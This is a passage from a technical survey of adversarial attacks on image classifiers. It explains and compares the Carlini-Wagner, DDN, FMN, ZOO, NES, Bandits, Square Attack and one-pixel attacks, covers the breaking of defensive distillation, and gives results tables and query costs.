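L0 has no useful gradient, so the attack uses the L2 version to find out which pixels it can do without:

1. Run the L2 attack, changing only the pixels still allowed to change. At first this is all of them.
2. For each pixel, multiply its change by the gradient of f, which estimates how much that change contributed.
3. Restore the pixel that contributed least, and never change it again.
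4. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, then return the last success.

In the linear example, the L2 attack changes the two features by −0.12 and −0.16. With weights of 3 and 4, these changes lower the score by 0.36 and 0.64. The L0 attack therefore restores the first feature, which contributes less, and runs the L2 attack again on the second feature alone, changing it by −0.25. Restoring the second feature as well would make the attack fail, so the L0 attack ends with one changed feature.

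JSMA works in the opposite direction, adding pixels to an empty set. The L0 attack may not find the smallest set of changed pixels, since it never reconsiders a pixel that it has restored. Restoring the pixel with the smallest change, instead of using the estimate in step 2, led to 1.5 times as many changed pixels. Each L2 run starts from the previous solution, which saves a great deal of time. It also starts with c = 10⁻⁴ and doubles c until the attack works.

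### The L∞ attack

Simply replacing the squared L2 distance with ‖δ‖∞ makes gradient descent perform very badly, because the L∞ norm depends only on the largest change and does not penalize the others. Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. The penalty pushes the first down to 0.48, while the f term, which favors larger changes, pushes the second up to 0.51. The second is now the largest, so the next step shrinks it and enlarges the first, and the descent keeps oscillating without reducing the maximum.

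Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold τ:

$$\min_{\delta}\ c\cdot f(x+\delta)+\sum_i\max\big(|\delta_i|-\tau,\ 0\big)$$

With τ = 0.45, both pixel changes in the example exceed the threshold, so the penalty pushes both down at once. The attack starts with τ = 1. Whenever it succeeds with every change below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and runs again from the previous solution. It stops when it can no longer keep every change below τ. Reaching 0.16, a typical result on MNIST, takes about 18 rounds.

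### The 2016 results

The table shows the average distances for random target classes, again with success rates below 100% in brackets. Carlini and Wagner ran JSMA on the logits, as originally described, and on the confidence scores. They set no limit on the number of pixels it could change.

| Norm | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Carlini and Wagner | 16 | 13 | 410 |
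| L0 | JSMA, logits | 56 | 58 | fails |
| L0 | JSMA, confidence scores | 45 | 110 | fails |
| L2 | Carlini and Wagner | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| L∞ | Carlini and Wagner | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| L∞ | Basic iterative method | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |
| L∞ | FGSM | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |

The L0 attack changed about a third as many pixels as JSMA on MNIST and less than a quarter as many on CIFAR-10. It was the first published L0 attack to make ImageNet classifiers output classes chosen by the attacker, and it changed under 0.5% of the pixels on average there.

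DeepFool cannot target a chosen class, so the fair comparison is with Carlini and Wagner's attack on the easiest wrong class for each image. In their tests, DeepFool's average L2 distance was 2.11 on MNIST, 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on ImageNet, compared with 1.36, 0.17 and 0.32 for their attack. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, later found a much smaller gap on CIFAR-10, with 0.18 for DeepFool and 0.15 for Carlini and Wagner. On ImageNet, DeepFool had the smaller average distance, 0.38 against 0.47, although it failed on 1.5% of images. Carlini and Wagner had written their own version of DeepFool, which may account for some of the difference between the two papers' results.

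The Carlini and Wagner attack's advantage under L∞ was small from the beginning. Against the basic iterative method, it was 16% on MNIST and 7% on CIFAR-10 for random targets. For the easiest wrong class on CIFAR-10, the basic iterative method needed less distortion, 0.0078 against 0.0092, so the paper's claim of less distortion in every case is not quite right. On ImageNet, all three L∞ attacks needed a change of 0.004 to cause an untargeted error. That is one level on the 0-to-255 scale, the smallest change an image file can store. The new attack's advantage was clearest for hard targets. It reached the least likely ImageNet class with an average change of 0.01, compared with 0.03 for the basic iterative method.

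### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted a technique for compressing large networks into small ones. It relies on a softmax with a *temperature* T:

$$F(x)_i=\frac{e^{Z(x)_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j/T}}$$

A high temperature evens out the confidence scores. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, for example 100, and records its confidence scores for every training image. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". The defender then trains a second network of the same design at the same temperature, using these scores instead of the original labels. Once deployed, the second network runs at the ordinary temperature of 1.

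In early tests, defensive distillation reduced JSMA's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that FGSM's success on MNIST at ε = 0.3 fell from 88% to under 1.5%. Papernot and colleagues believed that distillation made the network smoother, and the gradients seemed to support this. On CIFAR-10, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of 10,000 test images, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network.

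The gradients had vanished because distillation had inflated the logits. During training, the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network learns to make its logits about 100 times larger to compensate. After training, the division is dropped and the logits stay large. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the absolute logits on MNIST averaged 5.8 for the ordinary network and 482 for the distilled one. With logits this large, the confidence scores round to 0 or 1 and their gradients to 0, as in the Auto-PGD example.

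Most of the earlier attacks failed for this reason:

- **L-BFGS and DeepFool** found a gradient of zero almost everywhere and made no progress. L-BFGS worked again once Carlini and Wagner gave it a loss on the logits. Dividing the logits by T before the softmax also restores its gradient.
- **JSMA on the confidence scores**, the version that Papernot and colleagues had used to test the defence, had the same problem.
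- **JSMA on the logits** had usable gradients but failed because it gives every other class equal weight. In a distilled network, the logits of hopeless classes vary by large amounts, and JSMA rejects useful pixels because of them.
- **FGSM** also found zero gradients, but dividing the logits by T did not rescue it. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke defensive distillation with a few changes to JSMA. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, they divided the logits by T, took gradients of the resulting confidence scores and picked one pixel at a time. This modified JSMA reached the chosen class on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network it succeeded on 86% and changed 45 pixels, so the distilled network was, if anything, easier to attack.

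Carlini and Wagner's three new attacks needed no modification. They use gradients of the logits, which don't vanish, and if the logits are 100 times larger, the search finds a smaller constant c. All three attacks succeeded for every target on both datasets. The table compares the average distances for random targets.

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
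|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no protection. This fits their MNIST results well, but on CIFAR-10 distillation nearly doubled the L2 and L∞ distances. Even so, the L∞ distance of 0.023 is only six levels out of 255. They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found practically no correlation (−0.05) between temperature and L2 distance, although JSMA's success rate fell steeply as the temperature rose.

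Carlini and Wagner also used the margin κ to attack the distilled network without its gradients. With κ = 40, nearly every adversarial example computed on an ordinary network also fooled the distilled one.

The defence's developers accepted the result. In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) attribute the failure to gradient masking and to attacks that transfer from undefended models. Their revised version trains at a temperature of 1 and adds an extra class for suspicious inputs, but they tested it only on MNIST and call the evaluation preliminary. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) returns to high-temperature training and reports that the resulting networks resist PGD and have small gradients. Distilled networks had the same two properties, so a result like this needs checking with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits.

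### What the attack costs

Carlini and Wagner report that no attack took more than a few minutes per image, which is fast enough for an attacker. But their attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 and L∞ attacks, which is a problem for a defender who wants to attack thousands of images or generate adversarial examples during training.

Much of the computation goes into searching for c. Rony and colleagues found that the best c on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ depending on the image, a factor of about 65,000, and each candidate needs a new optimisation. With nine candidates and up to 10,000 steps for each, the L2 attack computed about 54,000 gradients per image on MNIST and 21,000 on ImageNet. Attacking 1,000 ImageNet images took over 35 hours on one graphics card.

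| Attack | Access | Norm | Goal | Required input | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | White-box | L2, minimum-norm | Targeted; untargeted with a small change to f | One image and a target class, or its label | A full optimisation for each c; about 21,000 to 54,000 gradients in the 2018 tests |
| Carlini and Wagner, L0 | White-box | L0, minimum-norm | Targeted | One image and a target class | A series of L2 attacks on a shrinking set of pixels; 2 to 10 times slower than an optimised JSMA |
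| Carlini and Wagner, L∞ | White-box | L∞, minimum-norm | Targeted | One image and a target class | One optimisation per threshold; about as long as the L2 attack from a single start |

### DDN: adjusting the length directly

Rony and colleagues removed c altogether. Their attack, *decoupled direction and norm* (DDN), uses the gradient only to choose the perturbation's direction. Its length depends on whether the last attempt worked:

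1. Take a step along the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, scaled to a set length.
2. If the current image already fools the network, reduce the permitted length ε by 5%. If not, increase it by 5%.
3. Rescale the perturbation to exactly ε, then clip and round the pixels.
4. Repeat, and return the shortest perturbation that worked.

Near the boundary, the attack alternates between success and failure. Each pair of steps multiplies ε by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the length keeps shrinking slowly while the direction improves. Scaling the gradient in step 1 compensates for another weakness of cross-entropy, whose gradient can grow by several orders of magnitude during an attack.

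The table compares untargeted attacks on 1,000 images from each dataset.

| Dataset | Attack | Average L2 | Gradients per image | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini and Wagner | 1.40 | 54,007 | 857 s |
| MNIST | DDN | 1.46 | 100 | 1.5 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini and Wagner | 0.154 | 36,009 | 1,793 s |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN | 0.150 | 100 | 4.7 s |
| ImageNet | Carlini and Wagner | 0.47 | 21,309 | 127,756 s |
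| ImageNet | DDN | 0.37 | 300 | 1,779 s |

When Rony and colleagues limited the Carlini and Wagner attack to 100 steps as well, its average distance rose to at least 1.59 on MNIST and 0.99 on ImageNet. Neither this attack nor DDN reliably finds the minimum distance. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, the average was 2.08 for Carlini and Wagner and 1.84 for DDN, but taking the shortest distance that either attack or DeepFool found for each image lowered the average to 1.69.

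### FMN: the same idea in four norms

DDN works only for L2, because rescaling every perturbation to a fixed length hinders the search in other norms, especially the sparse ones. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduces FMN, which instead projects the perturbation into the permitted region, as PGD does, so a perturbation already shorter than ε stays unchanged. For L0, the projection keeps the ε largest changes and sets the rest to zero.

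FMN also returns to the difference in logits, because large logits affect it less than cross-entropy. Let L be the correct class's lead over the strongest other class. Before each step, FMN sets ε by one of three rules:

- If it has not yet found an adversarial example, it estimates the distance to the boundary and sets ε = ‖δ‖ₚ + L / ‖∇L‖_q.
- If the current image is adversarial, it reduces ε by a small percentage, or to the size of the best perturbation so far if that is smaller.
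- If the current image is not adversarial but an earlier one was, it increases ε by the same small percentage.

The estimate comes from DeepFool's linear formula. The percentage shrinks as the attack goes on, so ε settles instead of jumping back and forth across the boundary.

Pintor and colleagues compared the L2 attacks, allowing about 1,000 queries per run. They ran each attack with several settings and kept the best result for each image. The table gives the median distances.

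| Model | Carlini and Wagner | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 1.49 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| MNIST, trained for L∞ robustness | 4.22 | 1.71 | 1.23 |
| MNIST, trained for L2 robustness | 2.78 | 2.56 | 2.50 |
| CIFAR-10, trained for L∞ robustness | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

The budget was far below what Carlini and Wagner intended for their attack, which may explain much of the 4.22 result. FMN usually beats DDN only slightly, and DDN did better on another defended MNIST model, scoring 0.79 to FMN's 0.94. FMN's main advantage is that it covers four norms with one procedure and usually gets within 10% of its final distance in fewer than 100 steps.

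*Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) keeps FMN's rules for ε but tunes the loss, optimiser and step sizes automatically. By 2026, Scionis and colleagues had included DDN and FMN in their pool of minimum-norm attacks, but not Carlini and Wagner's. Their procedure selected FMN for L0, L1 and L∞, and never selected DDN.

| Attack | Access | Norm | Goal | Required input | Cost |
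|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | White-box | L2, minimum-norm | Untargeted or targeted | One image and its label, or a target class | One forward and one backward pass per step; 100 to 1,000 steps |
| FMN | White-box | L0, L1, L2 or L∞, minimum-norm | Untargeted or targeted | One image and its label, or a target class; optionally an image that the network already misclassifies | One forward and one backward pass per step; up to 1,000 steps in the main tests |

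## What can an attacker do with confidence scores alone?

An attacker who can submit images and read the confidence scores can run most of the attacks described so far, but needs many queries to make up for the missing gradient. Some score-based attacks estimate the gradient from small changes in the scores and then continue as a white-box attack would. Others skip the gradient and try random changes, keeping any that help. In 2017, fooling an ImageNet classifier took hundreds of thousands of queries. By 2019, a random search could do it with an average of under 200, although it limited the perturbation in L∞ rather than L2.

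### Estimating a gradient by finite differences

To find out how quickly a function f changes with one input value, the attacker raises that value slightly, lowers it slightly, and compares the results:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{f_i^{+}-f_i^{-}}{2h}$$

Here h is a small number, and fᵢ⁺ and fᵢ⁻ are the results after raising and lowering the i-th input value by h. For the linear classifier from the first section, with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b, and h = 0.0001, the two queries for the first feature return scores that differ by 0.0006. Dividing by 0.0002 gives the first weight, 3. Two more queries give the second weight, 4, so the attacker has the full gradient without seeing the parameters.

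On a neural network the answer is only approximate. A smaller h reduces the error from curvature, which shrinks with h², but it also reduces the difference between the two scores, which can then be lost in numerical noise. If a service rounded its scores to two decimals, a difference of 0.0006 would usually not show up.

The main problem is the number of queries, since each input value needs two. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so one full gradient takes 6,144 queries. A 299 × 299 colour image has 268,203 values, so FGSM, which uses one gradient, would take 536,406 queries, and twenty steps of PGD would take 10.7 million. Comparing every altered image with the same original roughly halves the number of queries, to 268,204 per gradient for the larger image, but gives a less accurate result.

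### ZOO

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, made finite differences affordable by never computing a full gradient. Their attack, whose name stands for zeroth order optimization, minimises the Carlini and Wagner objective, ‖δ‖₂² + c · f, with confidence scores in place of the logits:

$$f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}\log F(x')_i-\log F(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

The logarithm matters because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all of the confidence, so the other scores barely change. It also recovers the differences between logits, which are all the attacker needs, since the sum in the softmax cancels when the attacker subtracts one log score from another. For the scores 0.67 and 0.24 from the first section, the logarithms are −0.41 and −1.41, which differ by 1, as do the logits 2 and 1. An attacker who sees precise scores therefore does not need to see the logits, unless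 some scores round to 0, as they do in the distilled networks of the previous section. The logarithm of 0 carries no information about the logit.

ZOO picks 128 input values at random, estimates their derivatives with 256 queries, updates those values and moves on to another 128. For the update, Chen and colleagues tried both Adam and Newton's method. Newton's method also uses the curvature,

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}\approx\frac{f_i^{+}+f_i^{-}-2f(x)}{h^2}$$

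which needs only one extra query, f(x), for the whole batch. Adam still did better in most tests. On CIFAR-10 with chosen target classes, its average L2 distance was 0.40, compared with 0.54 for Newton's method.

Large images need two further measures, the first of which is a smaller search space. The attacker optimises a 32 × 32 colour perturbation, which has 3,072 variables instead of 268,203, and enlarges it to 299 × 299 by interpolation. Some images have no adversarial example this coarse, so for difficult attacks ZOO increases the grid to 64 × 64 and then to 128 × 128 during the attack.

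The other measure is importance sampling. On the finer grids, ZOO divides the image into regions and samples variables most often from those where the perturbation has already changed the pixels most, instead of sampling uniformly. These regions tend to be near the main object.

Chen and colleagues compared ZOO with the white-box attack it is based on. The table shows the success rate, average L2 distance and average time per attack; the ZOO results use Adam.

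| Dataset and goal | Carlini and Wagner | ZOO |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 100%, 1.48, 0.5 min | 100%, 1.50, 1.4 min |
| MNIST, targeted | 100%, 2.01, 0.5 min | 98.9%, 1.99, 1.6 min |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 100%, 0.18, 0.2 min | 100%, 0.20, 3.4 min |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 100%, 0.38, 0.2 min | 96.8%, 0.40, 4.0 min |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 100%, 0.37, time not given | 88.9%, 1.20, about 20 min |

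The paper's claim that ZOO is as effective as the white-box attack is fair for the small images, but on ImageNet ZOO failed on one image in nine and its perturbations were three times as long as the white-box attack's. Part of this gap arose because Chen and colleagues stopped each ImageNet attack after 1,500 iterations, and they say that more would improve the result.

The times in the table understate how long a real attack would take, because the target ran on the researchers' own graphics card. At 128 variables per iteration and two queries per variable, 1,500 iterations take 384,000 queries per image. That is fewer than one full gradient would need at the original resolution, but enough to visit each of the 3,072 variables about 62 times.

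Targeted attacks on ImageNet need far more queries. Chen and colleagues took a photograph of a bagel on which their untargeted attack had failed, and tried to make the network classify it as a grand piano, a class it gave 0.0006% confidence. The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. It failed when it used the 128 × 128 grid from the start, and without importance sampling it first succeeded at iteration 17,403. Because this is one image, it is better evidence that such an attack is possible than of how many queries one typically needs.

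| Attack | Access | Norm | Goal | Required input | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | Black-box, score-based | L2, minimum-norm | Untargeted or targeted | One image and its label, or a target class | Two queries per value updated; up to 384,000 queries per image for untargeted attacks on ImageNet, and millions for a hard target |

### Natural evolution strategies

Finite differences test one input value at a time. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, instead change all values at once in random directions. They take the method from natural evolution strategies (NES), a family of techniques for optimising a function without derivatives. With n random directions uᵢ, the estimate for a target class t is

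$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(F(x+\sigma u_i)_t-F(x-\sigma u_i)_t\Big)\,u_i$$

Each pair of queries measures the slope along one direction. To estimate the gradient, the attacker multiplies each direction by its slope and averages the results. In the linear example, the slope along (1, 1) is 3 + 4 = 7, which contributes (7, 7). The slope along (1, −1) is 3 − 4 = −1, which contributes (−1, 1). Their average is (3, 4), the true gradient.

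This method saves no queries when the input has only two features. It helps on large images because the attacker can choose how many queries to spend on each step, regardless of the number of pixels. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 noisy copies of the image per step and passed the sign of the gradient estimate to PGD.

An estimate from so few queries is very rough. In 268,203 dimensions, its cosine similarity with the true gradient is only about 0.01. In a follow-up, *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) help explain why the attack still works. They ran FGSM at ε = 0.05 with the correct sign for a random 20% of input values and a random sign for the rest. The single step still fooled the network on more than 60% of ImageNet images. Half of the random signs are right by chance, so about 60% of all signs were correct, and the effects of that slight majority add up over so many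 input values.

For targeted attacks under L∞, also with ε = 0.05, NES reached the chosen ImageNet class on 99.2% of 1,000 images. It used a median of 11,550 queries, about a fiftieth of the number needed for one full finite-difference gradient. Ilyas and colleagues estimate that NES needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks. They did not test it directly against ZOO, and the two attacks solve different problems. ZOO keeps reducing the L2 norm of its perturbation after it first succeeds, while NES stops as soon as it succeeds within its perturbation limit.

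Using fewer queries matters when the attacker pays for them. Ilyas and colleagues cite Clarifai, which charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 image-classification queries after the first 2,500. At that price, the median NES attack would cost about $22, and one untargeted ZOO attack on ImageNet would cost over $900.

#### Using what gradients have in common

*Prior Convictions* also proves that NES is close to the best possible estimator for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. But attackers do know that gradients at successive steps of an attack are alike, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient entries. The *Bandits* attack uses both facts by carrying its estimate over from one step to the next and estimating one value for each square tile of pixels.

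The table compares untargeted attacks on Inception v3 with a limit of 10,000 queries. The averages cover successful attacks only.

| Attack | L∞, average queries | L∞, failure rate | L2, average queries | L2, failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,735 | 22.2% | 2,938 | 34.4% |
| Bandits | 1,117 | 4.6% | 1,858 | 15.5% |

These averages understate the improvement because Bandits also succeeded on harder images on which NES failed. On the images where NES succeeded, Bandits averaged 703 queries under L∞ and 999 under L2.

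| Attack | Access | Norm | Goal | Required input | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Black-box, score-based | L∞ or L2, fixed budget | Untargeted or targeted | One image and its label, or a target class | Average of 1,735 queries (L∞) or 2,938 (L2) for untargeted success on Inception v3; median of 11,550 for targeted L∞ attacks |

### Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce et al., 2019) uses random search and does not estimate a gradient. The attacker proposes a change, submits the result, and keeps the change only if it helps.

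1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe and colour channel, choose at random whether to add or subtract ε.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour channel, choose again between adding and subtracting ε, and apply the choice to the whole square.
3. Query the model. Keep the new square if it reduces the correct class's lead over the strongest other class, and otherwise restore the previous perturbation.
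4. Repeat from step 2, with smaller squares as the attack goes on, until the label changes or the queries run out.

As with FGSM, every pixel value stays at one end of its permitted range unless it reaches black or white first. Each square initially covers 5% of the image's area. On a 299 × 299 image, the squares' width falls from 67 pixels to 4 near the end of a 10,000-query run.

Squares work well because most image classifiers of the time were convolutional, meaning their first layer slides small filters across the image. A filter responds most strongly when the changed region covers it completely. If the filter is 3 × 3 and the attacker changes 36 pixels, a 6 × 6 square covers the filter completely in 16 positions, a 4 × 9 rectangle in 14 and a 3 × 12 strip in 10.

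Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these choices on a ResNet-50. Changing scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average. Changing rectangles with one sign per colour channel took 93, and changing squares took 73. Starting from random noise instead of stripes raised the average to 91 and the median from 11 to 26.

Under L2, all changes share one perturbation budget, so the attacker can't change one region without regard to the others. The L2 version therefore picks two windows at random, removes the perturbation from one, and uses the freed budget to add a pattern with two peaks of opposite sign to the other.

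The next table gives the average number of queries for untargeted attacks on ImageNet, with the failure rate in brackets. SignHunter searches for the gradient's signs by flipping them in groups, and SimBA tries small steps along a fixed set of directions.

| Norm and limit | Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 0.05 | Bandits | 957 (3.4%) | 727 (1.4%) | 394 (2.0%) |
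| L∞, 0.05 | SignHunter | 471 (1.0%) | 129 (0.1%) | 95 (0.3%) |
| L∞, 0.05 | Square Attack | 197 (0.3%) | 73 (0.0%) | 31 (0.0%) |
| L2, 5 | Bandits | 1,486 (9.8%) | 939 (6.8%) | 511 (10.2%) |
| L2, 5 | SimBA | 651 (35.5%) | 582 (12.7%) | 452 (7.9%) |
| L2, 5 | Square Attack | 1,100 (7.1%) | 616 (0.7%) | 377 (0.8%) |

(The Bandits figures differ from the earlier ones because Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed a bug in the attack's code, which had selected the test images without preprocessing them properly.)

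Square Attack's median on VGG-16 under L∞ was a single query, so its initial stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images. SimBA's lower average query counts under L2 on two of the networks are misleading, because it failed on many hard images and the averages leave those out. On the Inception v3 images where Bandits, SimBA and Square Attack all succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647.

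Square Attack needs 6 to 12 times as many queries under L2 as under L∞, but the L∞ limit allows changes with a much greater L2 length. Changing every value of a 299 × 299 image by the full L∞ limit of 0.05 gives an L2 length of about 26, five times the L2 limit. That L∞ limit also allows visible changes. Lowering it to 4/255 makes the changes invisible, but raises the average number of queries on Inception v3 from 197 to 1,013 and the failure rate from 0.3% to 5.4%.

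Targeted attacks need more queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues switched to cross-entropy loss for them because, on ImageNet, the strongest competing class kept changing and successive updates seemed to cancel out. On Inception v3, the L∞ attack reached every randomly chosen target class, using an average of 4,584 queries. The L2 attack failed on 33.5% of images even with a limit of 60,000 queries, a higher failure rate than that of Bandits or SimBA.

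A random search can rival white-box attacks if the attacker has enough queries. On Mądry and colleagues' defended MNIST network at ε = 0.3, the best white-box attack at the time reduced accuracy to 88.13%. Square Attack, a random search, reduced it to 88.25% with 50 runs of 20,000 queries each, or up to a million queries per image. AutoAttack includes Square Attack among its four attacks as a check that does not depend on gradients.

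| Attack | Access | Norm | Goal | Required input | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | Black-box, score-based | L∞ or L2, fixed budget | Untargeted or targeted | One image and its label, or a target class | One query per proposal; averages of 31 to 197 queries (L∞) and 377 to 1,100 (L2) for untargeted success on ImageNet |

### The one-pixel attack

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) describes an attacker who may change only one pixel, the smallest possible L0 perturbation, but can give it any colour. Each candidate solution consists of five numbers, the pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values.

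The attack searches by *differential evolution*, starting with 400 random candidates. In every generation, it creates a rival for each candidate by taking a random candidate and adding half the difference between two others. (The paper prints a sum, but describes the formula as the usual one, which has a minus sign.) For example, the positions (10, 12), (20, 8) and (14, 16) produce a rival at (13, 8). The attack then queries the model and keeps whichever of the pair gives the target class higher confidence. An untargeted attack can instead keep the one that gives the correct class lower confidence. The search runs for at most 100 generations.

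On the standard CIFAR-10 test set, changing one pixel in an untargeted attack caused three networks to misclassify 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4% of the images they had originally classified correctly. Targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong class, succeeded only 3.6% to 6.0% of the time. The paper's abstract reports a much higher figure, 68.36%, but it comes from a noisier version of the dataset and includes images that the networks had already misclassified. On ImageNet, altering one of each image's 51,529 pixels changed AlexNet's answer on 16% of 150 images.

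The attack takes many queries for such a small change, averaging 12,400 to 20,000 on the noisier CIFAR-10 images and 25,600 on ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so trying each one in the eight colours that have every channel fully on or off would take 8,192 queries. The change is also fairly easy to see, since it moved each colour channel of the chosen pixel by about half of its range.

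The results do show that a fair number of images lie close enough to a decision boundary that changing a single pixel can move them across it. For practical L0 attacks, searches that may change more values have replaced this method. One example is Sparse-RS, which also needs only scores.

| Attack | Access | Norm | Goal | Required input | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel attack | Black-box, score-based | L0, one pixel (up to three values) | Untargeted or targeted | One image and its label, or a target class | Up to about 40,000 queries; averages of 12,400 to 25,600 |

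### Score-based attacks in 2026

Square Attack is still one of the strongest options for an attacker who has only the scores. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query-based attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Among the score-based ones, Square Attack was the best random search and SignHunter the best gradient estimator. The only attacks that did better overall also used a substitute model.

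Researchers have since looked for cases where Square Attack is slow. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) tests it on Inception v3 and on ViT-B/16, a transformer. The average was similar on both, at 221 and 204 queries, but the median was 31 on Inception v3 and 102 on ViT-B/16. This is probably because the stripes it starts with suit convolutional networks, and the attack predates vision transformers.

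On the hardest 5% of images for Inception v3, Square Attack needed an average of 2,779 queries, so these images accounted for more than half of all the queries it used. RIBA, the paper's own attack, needed significantly fewer on such images. It is therefore more useful on images that are hard for Square Attack than on the many that take only a few dozen queries.

An untargeted attack can waste queries by moving towards one wrong class and then another. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) addresses this by choosing a target class during the attack. Square Attack usually minimises the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class, which already steers it towards the nearest boundary. With cross-entropy loss, it lacks this guidance and drifts between classes, so committing to one target helps more.

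Other researchers have moved away from pixel norms. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) presents attacks that work inside a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many small steps. The attacker alters the model's internal representation of the image, and the paper assesses the results with measures of image quality. Moving an older attack into this setting may not work. In a small synthetic test, NES with 8 queries per step fooled the classifier in only 10% of runs, because each denoising step pulled the sample back towards its original class. ATG, which guides the denoising itself, succeeded in every run. On real images, the paper's attacks use 360 or 720 queries each.

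*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes score-based attacks as generally stronger than decision-based ones and harder to defend against. A defender can disturb the scores without changing the labels, as *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) does by rescaling all the logits together. A simpler defense is to show the attacker only the label.

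## What can an attacker do with predicted labels alone?

An attacker who sees only the predicted label can find perturbations nearly as small as those of white-box attacks, but usually needs thousands of queries per image. Most of these decision-based attacks start from an image that the model already misclassifies and move it towards the original, checking that the label is still wrong. In 2017, such an attack took about 1.2 million queries per image on ImageNet. By 2020, an attack designed for L∞ could fool ImageNet classifiers with fewer than 750 queries on average.

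### Why a label says nothing until it flips

In the linear example from the first section, the score starts at 1 and the label changes when the score falls below 0. An attacker who sees the score can measure its slope by making tiny changes to the input. An attacker who sees only the label gets the same label before and after any perturbation shorter than 0.2, whatever its direction, so the estimated slope is 0. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) point out in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* that Carlini and Wagner's loss becomes a step function if computed from labels, which gives an optimiser no slope to use.

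Labels are informative only near the decision boundary, where a small change to the image can flip them. An attacker with one misclassified image can find a boundary point by binary search between that image and the original. Suppose the two are a distance of 10 apart. The attacker queries the midpoint. If the model misclassifies it, the midpoint replaces the misclassified endpoint; otherwise, it replaces the original endpoint. Each query halves the gap, so ten queries locate a boundary point to within 10/2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0098.

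An untargeted attack can usually start from random noise, since models rarely give it the same label as the original image. A targeted attack must start from an image that the model already assigns to the target class. Targeted white-box and score-based attacks don't need such an image, because they can start from the original and change it to raise the target class's score.

### The Boundary Attack

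Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the first label-only attack that worked directly on ImageNet networks. Their Boundary Attack is a random walk along the boundary:

1. Take a random sideways step from the current misclassified image, adjusted so that the distance to the original stays the same.
2. Query the model. If the label is now correct, discard the step and try another.
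3. Otherwise, take a small step towards the original and query again. Keep the new image if the model still misclassifies it.
4. Repeat until the steps towards the original have shrunk to almost nothing.

The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the sideways steps, about half of those steps should leave the image misclassified. The attack shortens them when far fewer do and lengthens them when half or more do. It also shortens the step towards the original if that step fails too often, and lengthens it if it succeeds too often.

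Brendel and colleagues reported the median squared change per input value. The table converts their results for untargeted attacks to L2 lengths.

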